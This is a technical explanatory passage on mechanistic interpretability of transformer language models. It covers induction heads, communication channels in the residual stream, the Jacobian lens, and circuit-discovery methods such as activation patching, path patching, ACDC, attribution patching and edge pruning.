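Elhage and colleagues computed composition scores for every pair of heads in the two layers. The scores indicated K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token and less strongly to the current token and the token two back.

To test the proposed mechanism, the team repeated a sequence of tokens sampled at random from the vocabulary three times. Knowing which tokens usually follow one another doesn't help predict such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one.

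A second test used the eigenvalue measure that had identified copying heads in one-layer models. An induction head should match identical tokens when it attends and copy tokens when it writes, so both tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive values on both. This was new evidence, even though the team first noticed these heads for their large K-composition and then examined the K-composition term. The K-composition score reflects only the size of a matrix, so reversing the sign of every entry would leave the score unchanged but make the head avoid matches.

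The published diagram of composition scores was wrong because the team's software had reordered the matrices in each product to save computation. Moving the last matrix to the front leaves a product's eigenvalues essentially unchanged but can change its Frobenius norm. The software had accidentally measured how much an induction head's query drew on the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. This quantity is high for induction and filters out most other composition.

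The corrected diagram still shows the connection to the previous-token head, with its importance unchanged. It also shows more composition, with two of the induction heads relying on another first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. These two may therefore match on more than one preceding token. The circuit is thus less isolated than it first appeared. The error affected no other diagram, so the tests on random tokens and eigenvalues still hold.

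### Virtual attention heads

V-composition creates virtual attention heads, which move information in two steps. For example, two previous-token heads in a row carry information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and suggested that virtual heads might already supply that information.

Each virtual head contributes a term to the expanded equation for the logits, but the model never computes that term separately, so researchers cannot simply set it to zero. Elhage and colleagues instead measured the contribution of all such terms by running the model repeatedly:

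1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Record each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path from embedding to logits remains.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs recorded in run 2. Every head in run 2 read only the embeddings, so this run includes all paths through a single head. Record the new outputs.
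4. Run it once more, adding the outputs recorded in run 3. The second-layer heads in run 3 could read what the first layer had written, so this run also includes paths through two heads.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the contribution of the paths just added. Paths through two heads contributed little in this model, and most of the benefit came from single heads in the second layer. The previous-token head still matters, because it influences the induction heads through their attention patterns, which the procedure keeps fixed at their normal values. The procedure therefore measures only V-composition.

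### What made this circuit readable

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads and 432 composition scores, few enough to inspect in one diagram. GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of scores. Without MLP layers, information passes between heads only by matrix multiplication (apart from normalisation), so the matching table can be computed from the weights once the previous-token head's attention pattern is known. One connection also stood out, even after the correction.

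Copying is unusually easy to recognise because it maps each token to itself. A researcher can therefore test for it without knowing what features the model uses. A circuit that mapped a country to its capital would have no comparable signature in its eigenvalues.

### The 2022 case for larger models

Researchers could not read induction heads from the weights of models with MLP layers in the same way, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined them by behaviour in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

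This definition does not specify a mechanism. In GPT-2, which adds position information to the stream, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism for the same behaviour. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends there.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesized that induction heads provide most of in-context learning, the use of information in a prompt without any change to the weights. The paper measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Among the 34 models studied, those with more than one layer showed an abrupt rise in this difference early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed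 in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change.

Olsson and colleagues tested the connection between induction heads and in-context learning by altering the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which removes the need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the team presented its hypothesis about these models as preliminary.

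### What induction heads contribute to in-context learning

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, performing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two kinds of in-context learning depend on different heads. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrated a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

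Yin and Steinhardt ablated attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples the most. Ablating induction heads also reduced it somewhat, but in models above a billion parameters the effect was about the same as that of random ablation when they spared the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used. Much of the apparent contradiction with the 2022 results therefore came from the choice of measure.

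In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same division in three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale. Models deepened by duplicating layers during training, or by applying the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than a standard model did.

Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, and conjectured that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether models need this step. They trained a billion-parameter model without penalising its errors on tokens that complete a repeated pair. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. The model became much worse at repeating random sequences and showed no abrupt improvement in the loss difference. It averaged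 19.5% on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one, such as naming a country's capital, while a normally trained model averaged 20.6%. It did better than the normal model when the examples never contained the correct answer, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%.

Function-vector heads still developed in this model. Şahin and colleagues had weakened induction without eliminating it, so the remaining induction heads may have helped, but the abrupt change seen in 2022 is evidently not necessary for learning tasks from examples. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) instead strengthened induction by adding repeated random snippets to the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but accuracy on tasks with examples did not consistently improve.

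The evidence that induction heads perform literal copying has held up better. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. After they ablated 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it had repeated word for word before. Ablating the meaning-copying heads impaired translation but left literal copying intact.

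### An induction circuit that needs an MLP layer

In November 2026, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, in *What Survives the Reset*, tested an induction circuit in a 12-layer model with MLP layers. They first trained a donor model on 100 million words of English. Copying its layers into a new model, with fresh embeddings and a fresh unembedding, gave that model a head start in further training. They then copied only selected parts and measured how much of the head start remained after 30 million words:

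| Parts copied from the donor | Share of the head start |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |

When Fittschen and colleagues instead kept the donor and replaced the circuit (including the first layer) with random weights, only 6% of the head start remained. They also wrote a circuit by hand into a random model, using a few statistics from the donor but none of its weights, and this model matched the full donor. This is strong evidence that they understood the circuit's function. But the benefit was temporary, because models without the head start soon formed their own induction heads.

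The circuit depends on the first layer because that layer's MLP writes a constant vector at every position. A previous-token head has to attend by position, regardless of which tokens are there. This model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so a constant vector in both produces an attention score that depends only on the distance between their positions. Replacing the MLP's output with zero reduced one head's attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.03, while replacing it with its average left the attention at 1.00. An analyst who ablated only with averages could therefore wrongly conclude that the previous-token head does not need the MLP, because averaging preserves the constant vector that the head uses.

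## Which subspaces of the residual stream carry messages

An induction head works because it reads from directions that a previous-token head wrote to. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that attention heads could keep such messages apart by using different subspaces of the residual stream. The heads in GPT-2 Small can't all write to completely separate subspaces. Each head can write to 64 dimensions, so the 12 heads of a single layer are enough to fill all 768, and the model has 144 heads as well as its MLP layers. Messages could still stay apart if each used only a few dimensions.

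### Channels of one or two dimensions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for narrow channels of this kind in GPT-2 Small. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. For a head's OV matrix this gives

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each piece of a head reads the stream along one direction, vᵢ, and writes along one direction, uᵢ, with strength sᵢ. The team computed composition scores between single pieces of one head and the whole of another. Scores between whole heads had been too noisy to reliably rank pairs known to interact above random pairs.

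The test case was a circuit that other researchers had traced, for completing sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A duplicate-token head detects that John occurs twice, inhibition heads steer a later "mover" head away from John, and the mover head copies Mary. In each inhibition head, one piece out of 64 had by far the highest score with the mover head. In one inhibition head, that piece scored five standard deviations above the average piece. The duplicate-token head was connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces.

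Merullo and colleagues tested whether these channels matter by measuring how much more the mover head attended to Mary than to the first John. Removing the top-scoring piece from a single inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for one of the four heads. Keeping only the top-scoring piece of each inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the piece with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The directions a head writes to most strongly therefore do not necessarily carry a given message.

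The team then replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its channel's direction. Moving the output one way along this direction made the mover head attend less to the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made the head attend less to the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The channel thus carries a name's position but no information about the name itself.

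These experiments can mislead because a change along a chosen direction may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. As a check, the team swapped the channels' contents between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, but made the model choose the other name in only 35% of cases. Using a direction optimised for this task raised these figures to 111.5% and 45.1%. The channels are evidently a main route for this information, but the model's final choice also depends on other things.

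A channel with few dimensions can carry only a limited number of distinct signals. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing one. They varied three inhibition channels together and found that different regions of the resulting three-dimensional space directed the mover head to different positions in the list. With about ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the channels to the region for the correct object raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. The researchers had to supply the object's position, so this shows what the mover head can do with a good signal but does not improve the model's ability to produce one.

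The method found no narrow channel for key composition, the form that induction heads rely on, but only one pair was tested. No piece stood out between that pair, a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5. This may be because a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens it found, whereas a choice between the first and second name fits in one dimension. The method also cannot compute query or key composition in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, because the rotation changes with distance, so there is no single QK matrix to decompose.

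### A map of every connection

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored all possible connections in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, without choosing a behaviour first. The coupling coefficient C extends the composition score to any component that writes to the stream (the writer) and any later one that reads from it (the reader), including neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. Its square is a weighted average:

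C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here θₖₗ is the angle between the reader's k-th input direction and the writer's l-th output direction. The weights pₖ and qₗ are the shares of the reader's and writer's total squared strength, respectively, that lie in those directions.

The chance level follows easily from this form. The squared cosines between a vector and the d axes of a space add up to 1. A randomly oriented direction is equally likely to align with any axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and so does any weighted average of them. Components can communicate even when they score at chance, because a component that reads all directions equally receives everything written to the stream but scores exactly 1/d with every writer.

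Across the seven models, 70 to 89% of head pairs had a squared score more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three forms of composition. Many were below chance, which means that the later head reads directions unusually close to perpendicular to those the earlier head writes. Wang calls these pairs avoidant. GPT-2 Small had the following shares:

| Form | Above chance | Below chance |
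|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | 61% | 27% |
| K-composition | 55% | 34% |
| V-composition | 25% | 65% |

Training produces both patterns. In untrained models, only 2 to 3% of pairs were that far from chance on either side. In two Pythia models with public training records, strong coupling appeared within the first thousand steps, and avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing. Heads therefore keep some of their messages apart, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested, while many other pairs share directions more than expected by chance.

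A connection can be many standard deviations from chance without being important. To build the map, Wang therefore compared each pair of heads with other pairs of the same kind and the same distance between layers, and kept only the exceptional ones. This left 1,051 of GPT-2 Small's 28,512 possible connections between heads. The previous-token head that Merullo and colleagues had examined is the strongest K-composition writer into each of the model's five known induction heads. The connection is thus visible in the whole matrices, even though no single direction dominates it.

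### Ablating a community of heads

A standard network-clustering algorithm divided GPT-2 Small's map into five communities of heads. One had 30 members, including all five induction heads. Wang tested this community on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The "induction gain", which is the average loss on the first half minus the average loss on the second, measures how much copying lowers the model's loss.

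Replacing the 30 heads' results with their averages removed 94.7% of the gain, while doing the same to random sets of heads, matched for number and layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so most of the effect comes from heads that researchers could already identify by their behaviour. The remaining 34 percentage points are evidence that analysing the weights also finds useful heads that behavioural tests miss. Those other heads did almost nothing when ablated singly, so they are probably redundant with one another. However, the community contains a fifth of the model's heads, and in larger models it can include more than half the heads in a layer, so it is a coarse unit for explaining a behaviour.

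### A subspace that many heads share

Wang also looked for directions that matter to the whole model. The method adds up each possible direction's coupling with every attention matrix, the embeddings and the unembedding, and takes the ten directions with the largest totals. It then selects the two most strongly related to position compared with token identity. The Pythia models have no table of position vectors, so for them the selection also uses position information from activations.

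Deleting these two directions from the stream at every layer removed 82 to 96% of the induction gain in six models, and Wang calls them an "induction-critical subspace". Deleting two random directions had almost no effect. But the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. The table compares it with deleting the two directions along which the stream's activations vary most on ordinary text:

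| Model | Wang's pair: induction gain lost | Rise in text loss (nats) | Highest-variance pair: induction gain lost | Rise in text loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

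Even the smallest rise, 1.3 nats, cuts the typical probability of the correct text to about a quarter. In the Pythia models, a rise of 8 nats or more brings the loss near or above the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. A model with a loss that high could not copy a sequence, regardless of what the deleted directions had carried. Wang notes that the loss on the repeated half rose to the level of the first half, which shows that copying stopped, but the same would happen in a model that had lost all its abilities.

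The claim that Wang's pair has a special role in induction is more plausible in the GPT-2 models, where the pair does much less damage to ordinary text than the highest-variance pair. The damage is still large, which is likely because the selection method starts from the directions that the most components use. The result is better evidence that heads share a few important directions than that induction has its own subspace.

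### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 a team at Anthropic described another kind of sharing in its Claude models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model could put into words at some later point, even if it is not about to do so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and compute how a tiny change to the stream there would change the final stream at that position and at each later one. The answer is a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian.
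2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 text samples. The average, J, keeps effects that hold across contexts and drops those specific to one prompt.
3. To read a stream vector h, compute Jh, normalise it and apply the unembedding. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

The Jacobian lens, which reduces to the older logit lens when its matrix J is the identity, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. These directions outnumber the stream's dimensions and span most of the stream in the middle layers, so they do not define a subspace in the usual sense. But only about 25 of them are noticeably active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these directions with positive weights.

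Suppose a two-dimensional stream has three token directions and only one can be active at a time. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The rays span the plane, but almost every point in the plane lies off them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of the stream explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

### Causal tests of the J-space

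The lens selects directions by their effect on output words, so changing them is expected to change what the model says. Tests on intermediate steps are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. "Spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, and when the team swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

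Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the hidden step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each representation into a J-space part, with roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the J-space contents fixed, the remainder's effect dropped to 6%. This is the strongest evidence that such reasoning depends mostly on a small part of the stream.

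Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test of whether many processes read the same representation. The researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and every answer changed to the correct one for China. In the full study, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle those concepts by another route, or may represent them along directions that do not match any single token.

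The weights are further evidence that these directions are widely used. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Anthropic also reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. Some of this is expected, because the method selects directions for their effect through later layers.

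### Commentary and replications

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which information becomes conscious when a shared system makes it available to many specialised processes. In commentary invited by Anthropic (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), two neuroscientists who developed the theory found many parallels, but pointed out that the theory predicts dedicated neurons in the brain, while the J-space uses the same units that carry everything else. Four other commentators, who study AI consciousness, considered the case for a workspace inconclusive.

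Dehaene and colleagues' collection also contains a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a common format, and he regards the lens as a useful but crude approximation to it. His team reproduced several results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, some of them weakly. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thought might be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

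On the two-step questions, exchanging the answer's direction in Qwen always worked better than exchanging the hidden step's direction. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be similar enough that changing one partly changes the other, so exchanging the hidden step could affect the answer without any reasoning from country to capital. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Claude and found that exchanging the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answer. Nanda suspected that his questions were too easy, so the explanation for Qwen's result remains open.

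*J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the J lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Fitting it on 150 text samples instead of 30 made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues had studied only large models and left open whether small ones have a comparable structure.

### Available connections and used ones

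A strong coupling in the weights means that one component can affect another, and Wang states that the map shows only potential connections. Some evidence suggests that the strongest connections are active. GPT-2 Small has 140,927 neuron pairs in which one neuron's output direction and the other's input direction have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.2, while about 14 would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of the most closely aligned pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

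In other cases the weights show that two heads are connected but not what the connection does. Merullo and colleagues found another head, in layer 8, with a piece that coupled strongly to the mover head. Removing this piece barely affected performance on the John and Mary task. On ordinary text the head often attended to words that could plausibly come next, so it may help the mover head choose what to copy. But when the team pushed the stream along the piece's output direction, the mover head's attention changed only slightly on average, and inconsistently across examples.

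A model may not use information in the residual stream for a given task, even when the information is in a widely readable form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and replaced the language's name in the J-space with that of another. After they changed Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it. An analyst with the complete map of weights and the lens readout for this prompt would still have needed the intervention to tell which task depended on "Spanish".

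## Finding circuits by changing activations

To find out which connections a behaviour depends on, researchers change activations while the model runs. The most common method, activation patching, copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

### Activation patching

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test how much a component contributes to this answer, a researcher needs a corrupted prompt that lacks whatever makes the answer right, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. The test has three steps:

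1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but replace the component's output with the stored one. Let everything after it compute as usual.
3. Measure how far a score has fallen, such as Mary's logit minus John's.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of a set of components S as

effect(S) = M(original run) − M(original run with S patched)

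where M is the score.

Researchers can also copy activations from the original run into the corrupted one and measure how much of the answer returns. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) associate copying into the original run with necessity and copying into the corrupted run with sufficiency. The two directions give different results when components depend on one another. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one does no damage, but restoring one is enough to recover the answer. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting one destroys it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

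### Patching one edge at a time

Patching a component's output changes what every later component reads. To test a single edge, a researcher changes only what one component passes to another, which is possible because each component's input is a sum. Suppose an MLP layer reads the outputs a and b of two earlier heads and computes f(a + b). Let a′ and b′ be the heads' outputs on the corrupted prompt. Patching the edge from the first head means computing f(a′ + b), and patching the edge from the second means computing f(a + b′). All other components still receive a and b. The graph has two edges into the layer's single input because each term of the sum can be changed separately.

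The effects of the two edges need not add up. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − 1), with a = b = 1 and a′ = b′ = 0. The normal output is 1. Patching either edge reduces it to 0, and so does patching both. Each edge seems responsible for the whole output, and their separate effects sum to twice the drop from patching both. The same happens with whole components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect also includes its interactions with other components, which can hide its importance or exaggerate it.

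Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure how one attention head, the sender, affects a later component, the receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its corrupted output. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
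3. Run the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Recompute everything after it and measure the score.

Freezing the heads blocks every route that passes through a third head. The MLP layers are not frozen, so a path the team calls direct may still run through them.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence that mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and repeats one of their names. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of examples.

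The team worked backwards from the logits. They patched the direct path from each head to the output and found three heads, called name movers, whose corruption sharply reduced the logit difference. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. To test whether the heads copy names, the team passed names through the heads' OV matrices and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

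The next round of patching looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four inhibition heads. When the team corrupted them, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Further rounds traced the inhibition heads' values to duplicate-token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys to previous-token heads. The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
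| Previous-token | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the position after the first and send a similar signal |
| Inhibition | 4 | At the last word, read these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
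| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Together the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Induction heads usually predict the next token, but here their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". The team did not work out how they do this.

The inhibition heads could be transmitting which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from sentences with one or both kinds of information changed. The resulting logit difference was approximately

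2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. The name signal t is 1 for the original, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for a reversed one. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. When both signals were reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

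Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's, with all heads outside it ablated. C \ K is the circuit without a set of heads K, and M \ K is the model without them.

*Faithfulness* requires the gap between the model's score and the circuit's score, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. The gap was 0.46 and the model's score was 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

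*Completeness* requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K in the circuit. Suppose a model computes an answer by two identical routes and the circuit includes only one. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but ablating that route disables the circuit, while the model can still use the other route. There are too many sets to test them all. The gaps were small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which a search added heads to K one by one to widen the gap. That gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

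*Minimality* requires every head v in the circuit C to affect the logit difference in some setting. Ablating one head can have little effect while others do the same job, so the team first ablated a set K of other heads and then measured the effect of also ablating v, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

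A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, shows why faithfulness is not enough. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's, but ablating random sets or whole classes of heads revealed much larger differences from the model.

### ACDC, an automated search

Tracing this circuit took many rounds of manual patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The user supplies original and corrupted prompts, a graph of the model and a threshold τ. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

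1. Start with the whole graph as the candidate circuit H, and order its nodes from output to input.
2. Take the next node v and one of the edges leading into it. Temporarily remove that edge by giving v the corrupted value for that edge's contribution.
3. Compute how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of H. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 if they are identical.
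4. If the increase is below τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then for the remaining nodes.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. Out of about 32,000 edges, ACDC kept 68, all of which belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it tended to miss the negative name movers, which are heads that work against the answer, because removing them improves a score based on logit difference. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. The order in which it tried the edges also affected the result in one case.

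### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by treating the model as linear near the original run. For an edge from component w to component v, the estimate is

effect(w → v) ≈ (y_w − y′_w) · ∂M/∂x_v

Here y_w and y′_w are w's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, and x_v is v's input. Two forward passes give the outputs, and one backward pass gives the derivative for every receiver. In GPT-2 Small, this replaces 32,000 runs with the same number of dot products.

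Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that attribution patching identified known circuits better than ACDC did. They called the result surprising, since the gradient only approximates the effects that ACDC measures. They recommended using attribution patching to narrow the graph before running ACDC.

The linear estimate can be far off where a function is nearly flat. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and scores the first higher by 6. The softmax gives the first token 0.9975 of the attention, and the slope there is only 0.0025. If patching reduces the score difference from 6 to 0, the linear estimate of the drop in the first token's attention is 0.0025 × 6 = 0.015, but the actual drop is almost 0.5. A variant called EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted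 and original inputs, which captures much of the change that a single slope misses.

Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. They measured a sample of components and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26% lower than when the same computing time was spent on checking the largest estimates. But more accurate estimates of single components' effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because the effect of removing many components together also depends on their interactions.

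### Learning a mask

A third approach is to train the choice of circuit directly. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a trainable number m between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

m y_w + (1 − m) y′_w

Training adjusts all the m values together to keep the output close to the full model's while removing a required share of the edges. After training, the edges whose m values are above a threshold such as 0.5 form the circuit. Training takes a lot of memory because every receiver needs its own mixture of all earlier outputs. To reduce the work, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first discards edges with low gradient scores. The cut-off has to be low, because heads that matter mainly in combination with others, such as the inhibition heads, can have low individual scores.

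Edge Pruning finds a circuit of one size per training run. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAttr, which instead learns a ranking of components that yields circuits of every size. Each component has a score s. At every training step, MAttr picks a circuit size k at random and sets each component's mask to σ(s + c), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and c is the constant that makes the masks sum to k. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. Adding the same constant to every score leaves their order unchanged, so each smaller circuit lies inside the larger ones.

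### How the reference value changes the question

All of these methods replace an activation with something, and the choice determines what the experiment measures:

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | What depends on the component writing anything at all? |
| Average over a set of prompts | What depends on how its output varies within that set? |
| Its value on another prompt (resampling) | What depends on the difference between these two prompts? |

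The choice of sentences to average over also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because the original sentences always repeat one name and an average over them would have kept the signal that a name was repeated. They also averaged within each template to preserve grammatical information.

Resampling has the advantage of replacing a component's output with one the model really produces. But it can miss any function the component performs on both prompts, just as averaging hid a previous-token head's dependence on a constant vector from an MLP layer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It performed poorly with resampled activations but recovered both circuits perfectly when it set activations to zero. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for comparing methods, changing the type of ablation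 can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare discovery methods under fixed conditions. It covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the graph. The benchmark resamples everything outside the circuit and computes

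faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference for the circuit C, the full model M or an empty circuit ∅. A value of 1 matches the full model. Two scores summarise the results over all sizes. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

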